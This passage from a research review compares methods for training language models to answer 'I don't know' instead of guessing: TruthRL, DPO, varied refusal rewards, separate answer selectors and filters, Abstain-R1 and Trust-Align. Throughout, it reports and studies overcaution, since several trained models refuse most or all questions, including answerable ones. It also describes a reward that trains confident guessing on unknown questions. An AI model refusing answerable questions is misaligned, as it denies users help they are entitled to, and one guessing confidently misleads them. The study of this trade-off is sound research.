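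For Llama, relabelling and TruthRL produced nearly the same share of refusals, but the relabelled model was right on 37% of the questions it answered and the TruthRL model on 60%. Scoring a refusal as badly as a wrong answer almost eliminated refusals.

The comparison put relabelling at a disadvantage, because the model was prompted to reason step by step in the test, but the supervised training sets had taught it to give final answers directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 83.0% to 16.3% after ordinary SFT and to 2.4% after relabelling, when it refused 91.3% of the problems. After TruthRL, it scored 84.6%. Some of the relabelled model's loss on factual questions may therefore have come from no longer reasoning before answering.

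A fairer baseline trained Llama on its own reasoning, which ended in the right answer for known questions and in "I don't know" for unknown ones. It got 31.7% right on the four tests, about the same as TruthRL, but 56.8% wrong. TruthRL's much lower wrong-answer rate is good evidence that its reward helps, although the baseline's strict rule for counting questions as unknown may have given it too few refusals to learn from.

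Training on fresh responses seems to account for some of TruthRL's advantage over DPO. In tests with retrieved documents, Llama's average wrong-answer rate was 51.1% after DPO on a fixed set of pairs. When Wei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from the latest model's responses and trained again, the rate fell to 31.7% by the third round. A fourth round raised it to 42.8%, so repeated DPO was not a stable substitute for TruthRL, which had a rate of 18.8%.

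Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed knowledge labels to the reward, giving +1 for refusing a question labelled unknown. The wrong-answer rate hardly changed, and the margin of right answers over wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They suspect that the labels went out of date during training. So small a drop is weak evidence for that explanation, but the labels brought no gain.

Reinforcement learning depends on the grader throughout training. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model refused about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. A grader that rejects correct answers rewards guessing less than it should, so the model learns to refuse instead.

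### Does changing the price change the model?

Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three different rewards for refusing and tested it on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results move in the expected direction. Raising the reward for refusing from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each right one. Raising it to +0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones, because the model then has to refuse questions it would get right more than half the time. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest score, but their score is right answers minus wrong ones, which is what that reward trains the model to maximise. The model trained with +0.5 might be better for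 a medical service.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) tried a similar range of rewards on two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B. It added "I don't know" as a fifth option to four-option questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions.

| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Granite: right, wrong, refused | Qwen: right, wrong, refused |
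|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

If a model had the same confidence in all its answers, right or wrong, it would answer every question until the threshold passed its overall accuracy and then refuse every question. Granite, which was right on 47% of the questions before training, came close to this. Its refusals jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen, which was right on 68% before training, changed more gradually. With the highest reward, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, so its refusals were clearly selective.

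Adjusting the reward for refusing doesn't always change how often a model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL models with different rewards for refusing and found that the answer rate barely changed. They cite other work in which models with different rewards ended up in the same narrow, cautious range. The answer rate of Wei and colleagues' models did fall from 85% to 66% across their three rewards, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the data.

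### Refusals as a first stage

Reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only if the model produces one. Jha and colleagues found that Granite almost never refused on a set of competition mathematics problems, even when the prompt allowed it. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 raised its share of right answers from 46% to 66%, but the model still never refused.

They therefore added a supervised stage on MedMCQA beforehand, in two versions. One replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and the other replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. With a reward of −0.5, the model that started from random refusals then got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and refused 39%. The model that started from relabelled questions got 21% right and 34% wrong, and refused 44%.

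Random refusals could work better, even though Kang and colleagues found that scattered refusals don't teach a model to refuse selectively, because reinforcement learning can teach this later, once refusals occur often enough. Jha and colleagues attribute the worse result from relabelling to the large share of refusals after that stage, about 60% compared with 30%, from which the model didn't recover.

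They conclude that the relabelled start generally does worse, but their medical results don't support this. With a reward of −0.25, it led to 47% right and 45% wrong on MedMCQA, compared with 39% and 40% after random refusals. Changing the reward also had little effect on how often the model refused after the relabelled start, with refusals between 4% and 8% at every reward from −0.5 to +0.1. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of up to about 10 points could be due to chance.

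*Abstain-R1*, from April 2026, also uses SFT first, but its reward teaches something different. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples and then by GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. On an answerable one, it earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for refusing. (A separate point for correct formatting applies to both.)

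Under this reward, the model should never refuse a problem it recognises as answerable, even if it is unlikely to solve it, because a refusal loses a point and a wrong guess doesn't. The reward is sensible for detecting a missing condition in a mathematics problem, but it would train the model to guess on a question such as "Where is Benedict located?", which has an answer the model doesn't know.

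### Leaving the decision outside the model

A developer can also leave the model's answers unchanged and let a separate program decide which ones to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B. Their reward is 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is above τ. They stated τ in the prompt and tested the models at values they had not used in training.

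Four versions of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. The separate selector, which Terven and colleagues trained to predict whether an answer was right using four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, did better. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's judgement of its answers. On average over two thresholds, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of the test questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. Out of all test questions, about 16% got a right answer with the filter and 26% with the selector, while between 4% and 5% got a wrong answer with either.

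The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions, so they may have been too short to show what the method can do. The selector also did not generalize to Natural Questions, where it beat the filter but did worse under the scoring rule than refusing every question.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison and separated better answers from better refusals. For a model that answers a share *a* of the questions, they write its error rate on those questions as

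error rate = r₀/a − G_ans − ((1 − a)/a) · G_dis

where r₀ is the starting model's error rate. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the starting model would have got wrong. In the invented test from the first section, r₀ is 0.6, *a* is 0.5, G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 44/50, which gives 1.2 − 0.88 = 0.32, or 16 wrong answers out of 50.

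TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to refuse than a good filter on the starting model, set to the same answer rate. The best filter for this test sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. On average over three models and three tests, the starting model had answered incorrectly on 84.6% of the questions the filter withheld and 84.3% of those TruthRL refused. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more accurately.

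They therefore trained models only to answer accurately and added a filter that uses the model's internal activity. At equal answer rates, the error rate on answered questions was on average 8.1 points lower than with relabelling, a substantial advantage. It was only 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL, and the filter did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The developer can adjust the filter without retraining the model, but the filter needs access to the model's internal activity, and the system has to generate an answer before it can withhold it.

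### More refusals along the same trade-off

Thakur and colleagues tested three models on *Minecraft* questions. Trust-Align 3B and 7B had learned to refuse through preference training, and Abstain-R1 had learned through reinforcement learning.

| Model | Correct refusals | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy, starting model | Answer accuracy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
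| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 44.9% |

Answer accuracy counts every answerable question, including those the model refused. Before training, the 7B model correctly refused 57.0% of the unanswerable questions, and the 3B model far fewer. Training increased correct refusals in all three models but also made them attempt fewer answerable questions, and none beat the best trade-off between the two among other models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's correct refusals while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions.

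Trust-Align 3B hardly distinguished the answerable questions it could handle from those it couldn't. Its starting model was 43.2% accurate on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B refused, not much below the starting model's overall accuracy of 49.1%. Trust-Align 3B was only about as accurate on the questions it attempted as the starting model was on the questions that model attempted.

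Abstain-R1's prompt alone raised the untrained 3B model's correct refusals from 35.7% to 75.7%. With that prompt, the untrained model attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions. Training then raised correct refusals by another 12.0 points and lowered attempts by only 2.8 points. So Abstain-R1 didn't beat the best of the other models, many of them much larger, but it refused more selectively than the untrained model.

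None of the three was trained by plain relabelling, in which the labels depend on what the model itself knows. Trust-Align was trained to refuse whenever the documents lacked the answer, but this test also accepts answers from memory, so some of its needless refusals followed from its training. Abstain-R1 was trained without documents. The results show that a large rise in correct refusals can come mostly from a general reluctance to answer, which a test can reveal only if it includes answerable questions. They can't show how much of that reluctance relabelling would produce in the same models.
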